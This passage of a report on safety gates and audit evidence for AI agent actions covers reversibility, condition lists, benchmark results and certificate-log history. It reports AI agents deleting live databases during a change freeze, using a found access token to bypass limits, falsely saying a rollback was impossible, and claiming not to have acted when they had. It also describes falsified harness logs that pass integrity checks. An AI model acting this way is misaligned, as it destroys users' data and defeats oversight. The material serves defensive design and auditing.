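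The review is most worrying for R1, the class in which the agent may act first and tell someone afterwards. Sufi agreed with the registry on only one of its 31 tools and rated the other 30 closer to irreversible. If those ratings are right, the draft would let agents act without permission in many cases where nobody could fully restore the earlier state.

Waghmare and Sufi also estimated how often a gate based on their classes would interrupt an agent, using recordings of 1,209 ordinary runs from two public benchmarks that covered tasks such as banking, travel and shopping. The gate would have required approval for 1,904 calls, about 22% of the total. Saving the earlier state removed only one of these requests, because it could replace approval only for some additions to private files, which were rare in these tasks. Saved copies would help more with an agent that mainly edits files, but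 they may do little to reduce approvals for agents that deal with customers.

### When an undo destroys later work

An undo can also cause a loss of its own. Waghmare and Sufi saved a copy of a text file, made the agent's edit, added a colleague's later edit, and then tried three ways to remove what the agent had done:

- **Restoring the whole saved copy** erased the colleague's work in all eight trials.
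- **Restoring only if nobody had changed the file since** kept the colleague's work in all eight, but left the agent's mistake in place.
- **Removing only the agent's edit** worked in all four trials where the colleague had changed a different paragraph. In the four where both had changed the same line, the software left the file for a person to sort out.

The same thing happened in a database. The agent created a table, and somebody else added a row to it. Deleting the table to undo the agent's action also deleted that row. The database then matched its state before the agent acted, so a test that only compared those states would have reported a perfect recovery.

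Another experiment used Git, a system that records versions of code. The registry lists saving a new version as restorable. When the agent saved one while combining two lines of work, the documented undo restored the files but not the record that the combination was still in progress.

These files were small and artificial, so they show that such losses can occur but not how often. The risk applies to any system that saves whole copies, including Fokou's. A company should test its undo on files that other people have since changed, and should expect undo to be least reliable where many people share the same data.

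### The value of waiting

An undo lets a company act now and correct a mistake later. If an action can't be undone, the company can wait for better information before acting, but waiting has drawbacks. Economists have studied this choice since 1974, when Arrow and Fisher published *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Claude Henry published a paper on irreversible decisions. For example, if people may later learn how valuable a wild valley is, developing it today gives up the chance to use that knowledge. An ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out this loss.

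*What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) sets out the argument using two periods. The decision-maker can wait, learn the facts and decide in the second period, or act in the first and have no decision left to make.

Suppose the manufacturer will earn $20,000 from the supplier's next delivery if it pays today, and $18,000 if it pays tomorrow. There is a 5% chance that the new account belongs to a thief, in which case the manufacturer loses $240,000. By tomorrow, a clerk will have phoned the supplier and found out for certain. The manufacturer has three choices:

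- **Pay today:** 0.95 × $20,000 − 0.05 × $240,000 = $7,000.
- **Wait for the call, and pay only if the account is genuine:** 0.95 × $18,000 = $17,100.
- **Wait, but pay tomorrow without making the call:** 0.95 × $18,000 − 0.05 × $240,000 = $5,100.

Paying today brings an average gain of $7,000, so a company that compared it only with never paying would pay. Waiting for the call is worth $10,100 more than paying today. All of this advantage comes from the call, since waiting without it is worse than paying today. Economists call the $12,000 difference between waiting with the call and waiting without it the quasi-option value, which in this example equals the expected loss that the call prevents.

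The OECD likewise says the argument requires a chance to learn more, as well as uncertainty and irreversibility. A 24-hour hold on every payment is therefore a poor policy if nobody calls to check the payments during that time. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the argument also fails when people are very unwilling to accept less now in return for more later.

If the manufacturer in this example could recover a mistaken payment in full tomorrow at no cost, it could pay today and gain 0.95 × $20,000 = $19,000 on average. That is $1,900 more than it gains by waiting for the call, because it doesn't delay honest payments. So even a company that is good at checking should be willing to pay something for tools whose actions can be undone.

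### Where these methods fail

No backup can retrieve information from somebody who has read it. *Revisable by Design* says that a sender can compensate for an email by sending a correction, whereas Waghmare and Sufi treat deliberate delivery to outsiders as irreversible. Both can be right, depending on the email. A correction is enough if the email gave the wrong meeting time, but not if it sent a customer's medical file to a stranger. To prevent the second mistake, the company would have to delay the email long enough for someone to check it, or block the agent from sending such files.

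A tool that seems only to read can still leak private data, because the address of a web page can carry that data to whoever runs the site. In the benchmark recordings, Waghmare and Sufi identified the harmful action in 29 successful attacks. Their gate would have asked for approval before all 29, while a simpler gate that asked only before changes would have caught 18. Their gate would have caught the other 11 only because it treats web visits as possible leaks.

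Harm to people is also often irreversible. A clinic can cancel a prescription for ten times the right dose and restore the patient's record exactly, but this does not help if the patient has already taken the drug. A smaller first supply would not help either if a single dose were dangerous.

The chance of recovering a payment depends on how the money was sent and what the recipient does next. *Authorizing AI Agents on Payment Rails That Don't Forgive* ranks card payments as the easiest to reverse, bank wires as harder and confirmed blockchain transfers as usually final. A company can choose a method that is easier to reverse, but a thief will try to spend or move the money before anyone asks for it back, as the fraudster did with Baltimore's first payment.

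Delay can itself do irreversible harm. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, points out that waiting may gradually reduce the benefit of an action or miss the opportunity altogether. Suppose an agent that guards a company's network sees an intruder copying customer files. If it has to wait an hour for approval before disconnecting the server, the intruder may already have the files. The company can let the agent act at once, because a person can reconnect the server later. The decision is harder when a patient needs a strong drug tonight and the hospital can't find the patient's records. Giving the drug and withholding it could both do lasting harm, so the doctor has to decide on whatever evidence she can get in time.

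## Can the conditions be listed in advance?

Salfeld-Nebgen's prescribing rule covered the licence, the patient's age and the other drugs, but not the dose. Someone who started by asking how a prescription could poison a patient would probably have thought of the dose within a minute. Safety engineers work this way, from the harm back to the conditions.

### Working backwards from the harm

Engineers use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, to find hazards in aircraft, cars and medical devices. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides it into four steps. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent. They then draw a diagram of who controls what, and what information each controller gets back. Next, they ask how each control action could lead to a loss. Finally, they ask why a controller might take an unsafe action, including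 what it might wrongly believe.

The handbook gives four ways in which an action can be unsafe. For the $240,000 payment they come out like this:

- **Nobody takes the action when it is needed.** The account is genuine, the manufacturer withholds the money, and the supplier stops delivering.
- **Somebody takes the action when it does harm.** The money goes to a thief, pays for goods that never came, or pays an invoice for the second time. It might also go to a company under sanctions, or leave on the word of somebody with no authority to spend that much.
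- **The action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.** The agent pays before the clerk has reached the supplier, or after the buyer has cancelled the order.
- **The action stops too soon or lasts too long.** A single transfer has no duration, but a monthly payment could continue after the contract ends.

Most of these harms can be turned into conditions by stating the opposite. If the harm is paying a thief, the condition is that the account must belong to the supplier. The harm from not paying adds no condition, but it limits how long the gate can hold the money. A supplier might wait a day for a phone call without complaint, but not a month.

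The last step of the method shows where the company needs evidence. The agent believes the account belongs to the supplier because of an email, which a thief could have written. The company therefore needs evidence from a source the thief can't influence.

Working backwards can also shorten a list. The software release rule blocked a release over an unresolved comment about a variable name, and it would be hard to trace that condition to any loss. But the method depends on which losses people name at the start. A company that forgot about sanctions law then would never derive the sanctions condition, however careful it was afterwards.

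### Six conditions for the supplier payment

| Condition | Source | How the source could be wrong | If the answer is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goods arrived | The warehouse's delivery record | A clerk signed for the boxes without opening them | Hold the payment until somebody counts the goods |
| The invoice is unpaid | The company's payment ledger | Somebody entered the invoice twice under different numbers, or this morning's payments are not in the ledger yet | Hold the payment until the ledger is up to date |
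| The account belongs to the supplier | The bank that holds the account, or the supplier, phoned on the old number | The thief opened the account with forged company papers, or has taken over the phone number too | Do not pay the new account |
| The payment is within authority | The company's register of spending limits | The register still lists a manager who has changed jobs | Refer the payment to somebody with a higher limit |
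| The payee is not under sanctions | The government's sanctions list | The list spells the name differently, or names the company's owner but not the company | Do not pay, and ask the company's lawyers |
| The request still stands | The purchasing system's record of the order | The buyer cancelled by phone and nobody recorded it | Ask the buyer before paying |

The responses in the last column differ because some mistakes are more serious than others. Paying for a delivery a day late does little harm, whereas paying a company under sanctions may break the law. Muro argues in *After ‘Allow’* that a company should choose these responses in advance rather than leave the agent to improvise when a source returns no answer. He lists five: proceed, evaluate again, hold, refuse, or pass the case to a person.

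Muro, who works in technology governance, also separates conditions that need to be true once from conditions that must stay true until the action happens. In his example, a $42,000 payment passes every check. Three minutes later the company places the supplier under fraud review, and two minutes after that the queued payment goes out. The arrival of the goods needs to be confirmed only once, but another clerk could pay the invoice or the buyer could cancel at any moment, so the gate should check those two conditions last.

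His example shows that the table above lacks a condition about fraud reviews. Muro's own list, which he offers only as an illustration, doesn't include whether somebody has already paid the invoice. Two reasonable lists differ even for supplier payments, which are among the most familiar actions a company takes.

The agent may also send the gate a summary stating that all six conditions hold, but the summary doesn't establish any of them. For the goods, the invoice and the sanctions list, the agent can only repeat what it has read, and the gate could read the same records itself without the risk that the agent misread them. The agent's information about the account came from the thief's email. The agent would also be vouching for its own authority, and it can't know whether the buyer has cancelled since it last checked. A summary can still help a gate or a reviewer find the records to fetch.

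### What agents check without a list

A company would have less need to write down the conditions if agents reliably worked them out themselves. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether they do. Its benchmark, SafeActBench, published in October 2026, contains 656 invented cases from six fields, including healthcare, finance and customer service. Each interactive case has a list of facts that the agent must establish before it acts, and the agent can't see the list. For example, an agent that refunds a duplicate charge of $49.99 must look up that specific charge, not just another charge for the same amount.

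The researchers tested five models, each with two harnesses (the software that runs a model and carries out its tool calls), which makes ten configurations. Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code did best, with 67.2% of cases correct overall. Its results varied by type of case:

| What the agent had to do | Cases | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Judge a fixed action: allow, block or defer | 86 | 97.7% |
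| Investigate, then take no action | 175 | 63.4% |
| Investigate, then take one action | 131 | 60.3% |
| Take several actions in a chain | 132 | 60.6% |
| Take several actions with branching dependencies | 132 | 65.9% |

Accuracy on fixed actions is a poor predictor of accuracy on the rest. GLM-5.2, run in its own developer's harness, also judged 97.7% of the fixed cases correctly but had the lowest overall score, 37.7%.

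Most failures occurred before the action. In cases that should have ended with no action, agents stopped before finishing the investigation in 21.7% to 62.9% of runs, depending on the configuration. In single-action cases where an agent tried to act, it did so before the evidence was complete 37.0% to 66.9% of the time. The best configuration stopped early in 34.9% of the no-action runs and acted early in 38.8% of the single-action cases where it tried to act. Agents that collected all the evidence first usually acted correctly, in at least 93.2% of cases for nine configurations and in 83.3% for the tenth.

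Some of these failures are harmless. SafeActBench counts it as a failure when an agent stops early in a case where it should not act, or refunds the right charge without checking, because the agent was right by luck. So the 67.2% doesn't mean that a third of the actions would have caused a loss. But a company can't infer from a good result that the agent checked anything.

Agents do much better at judging a particular action than at investigating and acting for themselves. Three configurations were tested on the same 100 single-action cases in two forms. Given all the evidence and a proposed action, they judged 95% to 99% correctly, but when they had to investigate and act, they succeeded in only 28% to 52%. In a further test, Lin and colleagues supplied the proposed action in both forms and graded only the verdict. The gap for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code was 5.1 percentage points. The two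 tests used different cases and scoring, but together they suggest that agents struggle less with reaching a verdict than with deciding what to check and when they have checked enough, which a list of conditions would tell them.

Missing evidence did not reliably stop agents either. Lin and colleagues took 43 single-action cases and made one decisive record unavailable in each. The three configurations they tested still acted in 46.5% to 53.5% of cases, and in nearly all of those the agent had queried the tool that should have returned the record. A general warning that missing evidence doesn't imply safety made no clear difference. Oddly, agents became much more cautious when the requester claimed to have already checked the missing record, with one configuration acting in 6 of the 43 cases, down from 23.

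The benchmark also gives some evidence on whether people can agree on a list. For 120 of the cases, two members of the research team independently wrote down what they thought the agent had to establish. For 93.4% of the 813 conditions, they agreed on whether the condition was necessary. The cases were invented and tightly defined, so agreement on real payments would probably be lower. Two people can also overlook the same condition, and Lin and colleagues say their software checks do not prove the lists complete.

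### Agents that had already seen the warning

An agent may also find the deciding fact and act anyway. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair is safe, and the other is identical except for one change that should make the agent refuse or ask a question. An agent that always acts, or always refuses, gets no pair right. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of pairs right.

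In some tasks, the agent could discover the problem only while working. When agents failed to hold back in these tasks, the warning had already appeared in a tool's result 74% of the time. Pairs built around conflicting evidence were the hardest, with an average score of 28%. The supplier payment involves this kind of conflict if the file shows one account number and the email shows another.

The agents were also barely more careful when a task involved changing something. They refused or asked a question in 63.0% of those tasks and in 62.0% of the tasks that only called for a report. In 2.6% of the runs where they should have held back, they went ahead and then told the user that they had not. In those runs, a company that relied on the agent's closing message would not have known about the action.

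Liu and colleagues used models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are older than the ones in SafeActBench, and ran each task once. Newer models may do better, but the result still matters for gate design. Something outside the agent has to compare the record with the condition and block the action if they don't match, because sending the record to the agent is not enough.

### Giving the agent the list

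*PRIME* (Khosravi and Huo, October 2026) tested whether an agent that can see the list will follow it. The agents checked public records against written requirements. In one example, a report of a software flaw is ready for investigation if it has a description and either a link to a published advisory or both a severity rating and a reviewed advisory. PRIME fixes the acceptable combinations before the agent checks anything. A separate program records the result of each check and accepts a conclusion only if a complete combination supports it.

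On 480 tasks, an agent that saw the requirements, the acceptable combinations and its own results still reported an unjustified conclusion 26.7% of the time. A plain agent that saw none of these did so 13.0% of the time, though it also reached a conclusion far less often. With the separate program in place, the rate was zero, which was guaranteed because the program enforced the same rules that the benchmark used to judge conclusions, and the checks were exact. The 26.7% is more useful because it shows that an agent can see the full list of conditions and still violate them.

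Other lists could usefully accept alternative kinds of evidence, as the example does with "either". A payment list could accept the bank's statement or a phone call to the supplier as evidence of who owns the account, so that a closed phone line would not block a legitimate payment.

A gate should also show the agent what is missing. When PRIME only refused, agents tended to settle for a weaker conclusion than the records supported, and scored 30.1 against a maximum of 59.2. Pointing them to the remaining checks raised the score to 45.5, and having the program run those checks raised it to the maximum. These agents only reported conclusions, but an agent collecting evidence for a payment could also give up early.

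### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent from Replit. On the ninth day he found that it had deleted a live company database, although he had ordered a freeze on changes. According to Tom's Hardware, the agent's replies confirmed that it had acted during the freeze and without permission. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote in a post quoted by NDTV that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production (live) database.

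In the Replit case, two conditions were false: that changes were allowed, and that the database was a test copy. Lemkin could have confirmed whether changes were allowed, and had already said they were not. Replit's systems should have been able to show whether the database was a test copy. Any list written beforehand would plausibly have included both conditions, because a freeze is an explicit instruction and software teams have long kept test data apart from live data. But nothing enforced either one. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit introduced automatic separation of the test and live databases, among other changes. This does more than a listed condition would, because an agent working in development then cannot reach live data.

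The agent also told Lemkin a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway, and LatestLY reproduces his post saying it worked. If he had accepted the agent's word, he might have given up data he could still recover.

The PocketOS deletion happened on April 24, 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page. Crane, the company's founder, described it soon afterwards in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He writes that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when its credentials did not match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent Railway one request, which deleted the volume in nine seconds.

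When Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion, it wrote that it had guessed only staging would be affected and had not checked whether other environments used the same volume. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of what caused it. But Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, confirms that the volume held production data and that the agent used a token it had found on the user's machine.

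| Condition that was false | Who or what could have shown it | Would a prior list have included it? |
|---|---|---|
| The volume held no live data | Railway's record of which services used the volume | Very likely |
| The user had asked for the deletion | Crane | Very likely, since the agent's instructions already required this for destructive commands in Git |
| PocketOS could restore a recent backup if the volume went | Railway's documentation, or a practice restore | Probably, though many companies would have ticked it without testing |
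| The token could only change web domains | A check of the token's permissions | Probably not |

PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane says he had no idea it could delete a volume. He blames Railway for offering no way to restrict tokens. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process of creating one did not make the choice obvious. On either account, nobody at PocketOS knew of the danger, so nobody there would have listed it.

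Even a complete list could have failed because of the same token. Salfeld-Nebgen's design assumes that the agent has no credentials of its own. If PocketOS had put a gate on a tool named "delete volume", the agent could have bypassed it, because it sent the deletion as an ordinary command with a token it had found. Crane concludes that the check belongs with the hosting company, through which every deletion has to pass.

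Conditions are easy to name after a loss, so what people wrote down beforehand is better evidence of foresight. When the PocketOS agent confused staging with production, Railway's website already delayed deletions for 48 hours, and Replit's loss had been in the news for nine months. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the same kind of mistake happened again in July 2026, when Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and backups saved only part of the data. The main problem in these cases was that no mechanism checked the condition, rather than that nobody could think of it.

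### What a list leaves out

Nobody can prove that a list of conditions is complete, so critics can still argue that the next loss will come from a condition nobody has thought of. Khosravi and Huo measured the effect of such omissions in one setting. They had a language model turn the US regulation on reporting clinical trial results into a set of rules, then applied the rules to 1,999 real trial registrations. When checked against an independent tracker, 70 of the resulting conclusions (3.5%) were unsupported. The model had left out the deadline extensions that a trial's sponsor can obtain by filing a certification, and 55 of the 70 errors involved such a filing. If adding the missing rule had corrected all 55, the error rate would have fallen to about 0.75%.

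One omission therefore caused most of the problems, and the researchers could find it because they had the tracker to compare with. A company that makes hundreds of payments a week could similarly test a new list of conditions on last year's payments, including the ones that went wrong. This works much less well for a decision that nobody has made before, such as publishing the weights of a new kind of model.

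A harmful goal can also be split into permitted steps. Uchibeke's example limits an agent to $5,000 per payment and $25,000 per day. The agent could still send a thief the full $240,000 in 48 payments over ten days, and each payment would pass. To prevent this, the company would need a condition on the total sent to any new account.

Splitting can be harder to see when the steps differ. A company might let an agent freely change a supplier's account number in its files, because the change is reversible and moves no money. The later payment then passes a check that the number matches the files, which is roughly how Baltimore lost its money. Working backwards from the payment helps because the analyst will ask where the account number came from.

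Listing conditions in advance helps less when no single step does the harm. Suppose an agent leaks a customer list by putting one name in each of 4,000 ordinary emails. Each email looks acceptable, but together they leak the whole list. The company could count the names sent to each recipient, but only if it had thought to do so, and the agent could evade the count by using many recipients.

The third difficulty is purpose. Suppose a manager orders machinery the company doesn't need, because his brother owns the supplier. All six conditions hold: the machinery has arrived, the invoice is unpaid, the account is the supplier's, the amount is within the manager's authority, nobody is under sanctions, and he still wants the invoice paid. The company could add a condition that the buyer has no personal interest in the supplier, but the obvious person to confirm this is the manager. A colleague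 who knows the family might object, and supporters of human review have this kind of knowledge in mind.

### Refusing by default

The usual solution to incomplete lists is to have the gate block anything it doesn't recognise and send it to a person. VeriWeave does this, and the rule prevented many false approvals in its simulated tests. Blocking by default also deals with missing evidence. If the sanctions service doesn't respond, the gate holds the payment, whereas many of the agents in SafeActBench went ahead without the record.

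But this protects only against unlisted actions and can still miss unlisted conditions. A prescription for ten times the right dose is a familiar action and has every attestation the rule requires, so the gate would not flag it as unusual. The clinical trial rules failed in the same way, because they led to a confident conclusion about a case they appeared to cover.

A company can reduce this problem by defining "familiar" more narrowly. It could let a payment through without a person's review only if the payee, the account and the rough amount all match earlier payments that caused no trouble. The $240,000 payment would then go to a person because the account is new, even if nobody had written down that the account must belong to the supplier. A dose far above any the clinic had prescribed would go to a pharmacist. The manager's order from his brother would still pass if the manager had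 ordered from him for years.

A narrower definition delays more legitimate payments. A person would have to approve every new supplier and every existing supplier that changed banks. These reviewers also make mistakes, as Yan's experiment showed. They would probably do better if the gate showed them what was unfamiliar, such as "first payment to this account", and not only that the case needed approval.

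The person who refuses can also improve the list. If she stops a payment because the supplier is under fraud review, the company can add that condition the same day, before it loses any money.

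## What does a source's record prove?

The company needs a record that shows whether each condition on the list holds. Suppose the gate for the $240,000 payment receives two records, each with a valid signature from the system that keeps it. The warehouse's record shows that a delivery arrived, and the payment ledger shows no earlier payment of the invoice. The company could still be about to pay for empty boxes or pay the same invoice twice.

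### Authorship, integrity, completeness and truth

The company wants to know four things about the ledger, and a signature helps with only two of them:

| Property | Question | What a valid signature shows |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship | Did the ledger system produce this record? | Somebody with the system's private key signed it |
| Integrity | Has anyone changed it since? | The text is the text that was signed |
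| Completeness | Does it include every payment? | Nothing |
| Truth | Did the listed payments happen as described? | Nothing |

Signing software can sign a false statement as easily as a true one, and it can't sign an entry that nobody wrote. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, compared agents' reports with what the agents had done on 108 tasks and confirmed false claims of completion from every model they tested. If the agents had signed those reports, the signatures would have been valid despite the false claims.

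Completeness matters most when a condition depends on something being absent. Three of the six conditions for the supplier payment are like this: nobody has paid the invoice, the payee is not on the sanctions list, and the buyer has not cancelled the order. A delivery record can support the claim that the goods arrived even if the warehouse has lost half its other records. But a ledger with no entry for the invoice shows that the invoice is unpaid only if the ledger contains every payment.

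The chained fingerprints in Salfeld-Nebgen's log expose later changes to old entries, but an event that the software never recorded leaves no gap. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding such a chain to the record kept by a coding agent's harness, then making the harness falsify that record as it ran. The harness left out the model's reply in 14 runs and invented a sentence the model had never produced in another 14, and the chain passed verification in all 28.

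Omissions also happen by accident. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent, a widely used harness, without modifying it. In 19 of 28 runs with one model, the harness's record looked complete and its contents were accurate, but it lacked tool calls that the model had made. The harness had rejected some replies, for example because they contained several calls at once, and had recorded neither the replies nor the rejections.

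### A record from a second writer

Dai and colleagues found these omissions because they also kept a log outside the harness. Any harness has to send requests to a model and act on a computer, so the researchers recorded the activity at both points with software the harness could not control. When they compared the two records, omissions appeared only in the outside log, and inventions or changes only in the harness's record.

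In 84 runs whose comparison rules were fixed beforehand, this method found 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no false alarms on the unaltered records. Careful reading did much worse on a separate set of 115 pairs. The best AI reader identified 49% of the altered records and wrongly suspected 5% of the originals. Human volunteers, with three reading each record, identified 37% by majority vote and wrongly suspected 10%.

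The outside log can also miss falsehoods in the record. The last tool result in a run never goes back to the model, so the harness can change it without creating a mismatch in the recorded traffic. If the harness deceives the model, the traffic log contains the same falsehood as the record. Dai and colleagues built a harness that reported failed tests as passed, and detected all 11 cases only because the outside log had separately recorded that the test program ended in failure. They tested five harnesses on tasks lasting at most seven minutes, so longer and messier work may produce more meaningless mismatches.

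A company's bank already keeps a separate record of its payments. The statement lists every payment that leaves the account, whether or not the agent logged it.

### Which claims can anyone check?

Companies make broad claims about their agents, such as "our agent is safe" or "a person approves every external email". Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that nobody can check such a claim until it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the matter and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent is safe" is too vague to check, whatever the logs contain. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records.

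For claims that every action met a policy, the rule allows three verdicts:

- **Supported:** the evidence shows that the records captured every action the claim covers, and each action complied.
- **Contradicted:** the records establish at least one violation. If the violation is a missing approval, the log that should contain the approval must be complete.
- **Undecidable:** neither of the above is true, and the auditor names the record that is missing.

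Zhao works through the email claim with a teaching example about an invented firm. Nobody ran an agent for it. The firm must first narrow its claim to say that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March complied with version 3 of a policy called P-7. P-7 requires a signed-in person to approve a permission that names the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint before the email goes out. One permission may cover several documents for the same recipient.

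The agent writes one log. The authorisation server, which issues permissions, writes another. The mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, writes a third.

| Email | Agent's log | Authorisation server's log | Mail gateway's log | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Names a permission | A person approved this recipient and attachment | Delivered the same attachment to the same recipient four seconds later | Complied |
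| 2 | Shows a confirmation in the agent's own chat window | Complete, with no permission for this email | Delivered | Violated P-7 |
| 3 | Names no permission | The firm lost this hour's records | Delivered | Undecidable |
| 4 | No entry | No permission | Delivered from an account that the agent shares | Undecidable |

The second email contradicts the claim for the whole of March, no matter how many other records are missing. The user may well have clicked "confirm", but the agent's own interface recorded the click, and P-7 requires a permission from the server. The firm may have lost the permission for the third email, so calling that email a violation would be a mistake. The agent's log was signed and passed every check, but it listed only three of the four emails the gateway had delivered.

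If the second email had complied, the claim would have been undecidable, because nobody could show that the third and fourth complied. Even a verdict of "supported" would not have established the firm's original claim, since the narrower claim leaves out every email without an attachment.

### Why the agent's own log is not enough

Zhao adds three conditions for claims about agents and proves that, under stated assumptions, no reliable rule can return "supported" if any condition is missing. Each proof compares two versions of events that leave identical records.

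Suppose that in one version of March the agent sends two approved emails and logs both. In the other it sends the same two, plus an unapproved one that it leaves out of its log. The two logs are identical, so anyone who reads only the log must reach the same verdict on both. "Supported" would be wrong about the second version and "contradicted" would be wrong about the first, which leaves "undecidable". The conditions follow from comparisons like this:

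- **Coverage.** The auditor needs evidence that would reveal an unlogged violation, such as a gateway's record of every email.
- **Authorisation.** Somebody other than the agent must record that a person approved this recipient and this attachment. Otherwise the records would look the same if the agent had written the confirmation itself.
- **Completeness as well as integrity.** Signatures on the agent's log can't replace an outside record, because leaving out an email changes none of the signed entries.

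A single well-documented exception can disprove a claim about how an agent always behaves, while supporting the claim requires evidence about everything the agent did. This makes it harder for a company to reassure its customers, but it makes an auditor's work easier when something has gone wrong.

The conditions are necessary but not sufficient. The gateway's log covers every email only if the agent has no other way to send one. The PocketOS agent got around its expected limits by using a token it had found in a file. Zhao did not test the method on real records. The proofs assume that the gateway and the server accurately record whatever passes through them, so they don't cover an independent source whose records are false.

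### Stating what a record does not establish

People often read more into a record than it supports. A log entry marked "approved" becomes, in a later report, a decision that somebody considered and had the authority to make. Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, proposes that each piece of evidence should carry a statement of what it supports, what it assumes and what it does not establish. Some of his entries are, in simplified form:

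| Record | Supports | Assumes | Does not establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | A particular key signed the record | The owner has kept the key safe | That the signer was honest |
| Outside timestamp | The record existed by a certain time | Anyone can verify the timestamp independently | When the event took place |
| Recorded approval | Somebody recorded an approval under a stated policy | The approver's role and authority can be checked separately | That the approver understood the consequences |
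| Log entry | The event passed through the logger | Nothing can silently bypass the logger | That the log contains every relevant event |

For the supplier payment, the bank's attestation would be evidence that its files name the supplier as the account's owner. Relying on it would mean assuming that the bank had properly identified whoever opened the account. It would not establish that the supplier wants this invoice paid there. A finance manager who saw those three sentences on her screen would know what to ask when she phoned the supplier, but a green tick beside "account verified" would suggest that she didn't need to phone.

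Brömme also suggests measuring missing records by dividing the number of expected events that have a valid record by the number expected. If the bank statement lists 200 payments and the company can find approvals for 190, coverage is 95%. The 200 has to come from outside the approval log, because otherwise payments missing from the log would be left out of both numbers and coverage would appear to be 100%. Brömme has not tried the model in a working system, so it is unclear whether busy reviewers would read the statements.

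A record can have every field filled in and still be false. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) made 164 versions of three invented decision records, each version with one fault, and ran a standard format check on them. The check rejected every version that was missing a required field and accepted all the others. It even accepted a record in which the claim, rule, scope and limits were blank. He concludes that software can check a record's form, a reader has to judge whether its answers are specific enough to use, and only something outside the record can show whether it is true.

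### What hardware attestation adds

A signature on an agent's log shows which key was used to sign it, but not which software was running at the time. An operator might tell a customer that its agent runs an audited model, and then replace that model with a cheaper one. The new model's logs would still carry valid signatures from the same key.

Hardware attestation is meant to detect this. As a computer starts, a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module receives a fingerprint of each piece of software that loads. The chip signs a summary of these fingerprints with its own key. A separate verifier compares the summary with the values the approved software should produce. Each of the verifier's requests includes a new random number so that the operator can't reuse an old answer. If the model is also fingerprinted, replacing it produces the wrong value even when the agent's log looks normal.

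Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, proposes linking this statement to the record of a particular action by including a fingerprint of the action's outcome in what the chip signs. He tried the idea in four cases on one workstation:

| Case | Result |
|---|---|
| Expected software and a fresh request | Accepted |
| A changed measurement, standing in for a different model | Flagged as a mismatch |
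| An old signed answer sent to a new request | Rejected as out of date |
| A forged outcome attached to a genuine signed answer | Rejected |

The experiment shows that the steps fit together, but not that they are secure on real equipment. The chip was a software emulator, the record was invented, and the verifier was a simplified stand-in that did not check the manufacturer's endorsement of the chip. Sokolov also used a made-up fingerprint for the model instead of measuring an actual one. He says a test on real hardware should come next.

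Even a flawless version would improve only the evidence of authorship and integrity. An approved model on genuine hardware can still be deceived by a thief's email and pay the wrong account. The customer must trust the chip's manufacturer and the verifier instead of the operator. This is usually better, since the manufacturer has less reason to lie about one operator's model, but a flaw in the chip could affect every customer who relies on it.

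### DigiNotar and the public certificate logs

Zhao's proofs assume that independent sources are accurate. An intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, showed in 2011 how badly this assumption can fail. DigiNotar's business was signing certificates confirming that a particular public key belonged to a particular website. Web browsers trusted its signature, much as a payment gate would trust a bank's.

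*Operation Black Tulip*, from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reports that the intruder used DigiNotar's systems to issue false certificates, including some for Google and Skype. A browser that checked one of these certificates would find a genuine signature on unaltered text, but the text was false, so whoever held a Google certificate could pose as Google and read what users sent. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center, computers at about 300,000 internet addresses, more than 99% of them in Iran, checked the false Google certificate with DigiNotar between August 4 and August 29. DigiNotar revoked the certificate on the evening of August 29, the day it became public, according to the security firm Fox-IT's *Interim Report* on the breach.

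DigiNotar's own records were little help in establishing which certificates it had signed. Fox-IT's final report, *Black Tulip* (2012), found that the intruder had compromised all eight servers that managed certificates. The report, as quoted by CIO, said that DigiNotar generally kept its logs on those same servers and that there was evidence of tampering. A log on a separate machine might have survived. Investigators recovered serial numbers of certificates that did not appear in the official records. They identified 531 false certificates, SecurityWeek reports, but could not say that the list was complete.

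Dark Reading's *Stolen Digital Certificates Compromised CIA, MI6, Tor* says that DigiNotar also kept quiet about fraud it knew of, acknowledging it publicly only after attacks on Google's users had come to light. The article dates the first known false certificate to July 10. The Dutch government took control of the company, which then went bankrupt. People who rely on a source therefore need a way to discover its mistakes without depending on the source to admit them.

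Browser makers later adopted such a system, called Certificate Transparency. A certificate authority submits each new certificate to public logs, usually run by other organisations. Each log returns a signed promise to publish the certificate, and major browsers refuse new certificates that lack these promises. Anyone can watch the logs, so a website's owner can spot a certificate they didn't request. Outsiders can also compare fingerprints of a whole log over time to detect whether its operator has removed or rewritten entries.

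The logs make it hard to issue a false certificate in secret, but they don't prevent an authority from signing one. They publish what they receive without checking whether it is true. A small business that never looks at the logs may not notice a false certificate for its own site. Even an attentive owner can only ask for it to be revoked, and by then some visitors may have sent their passwords to a thief.

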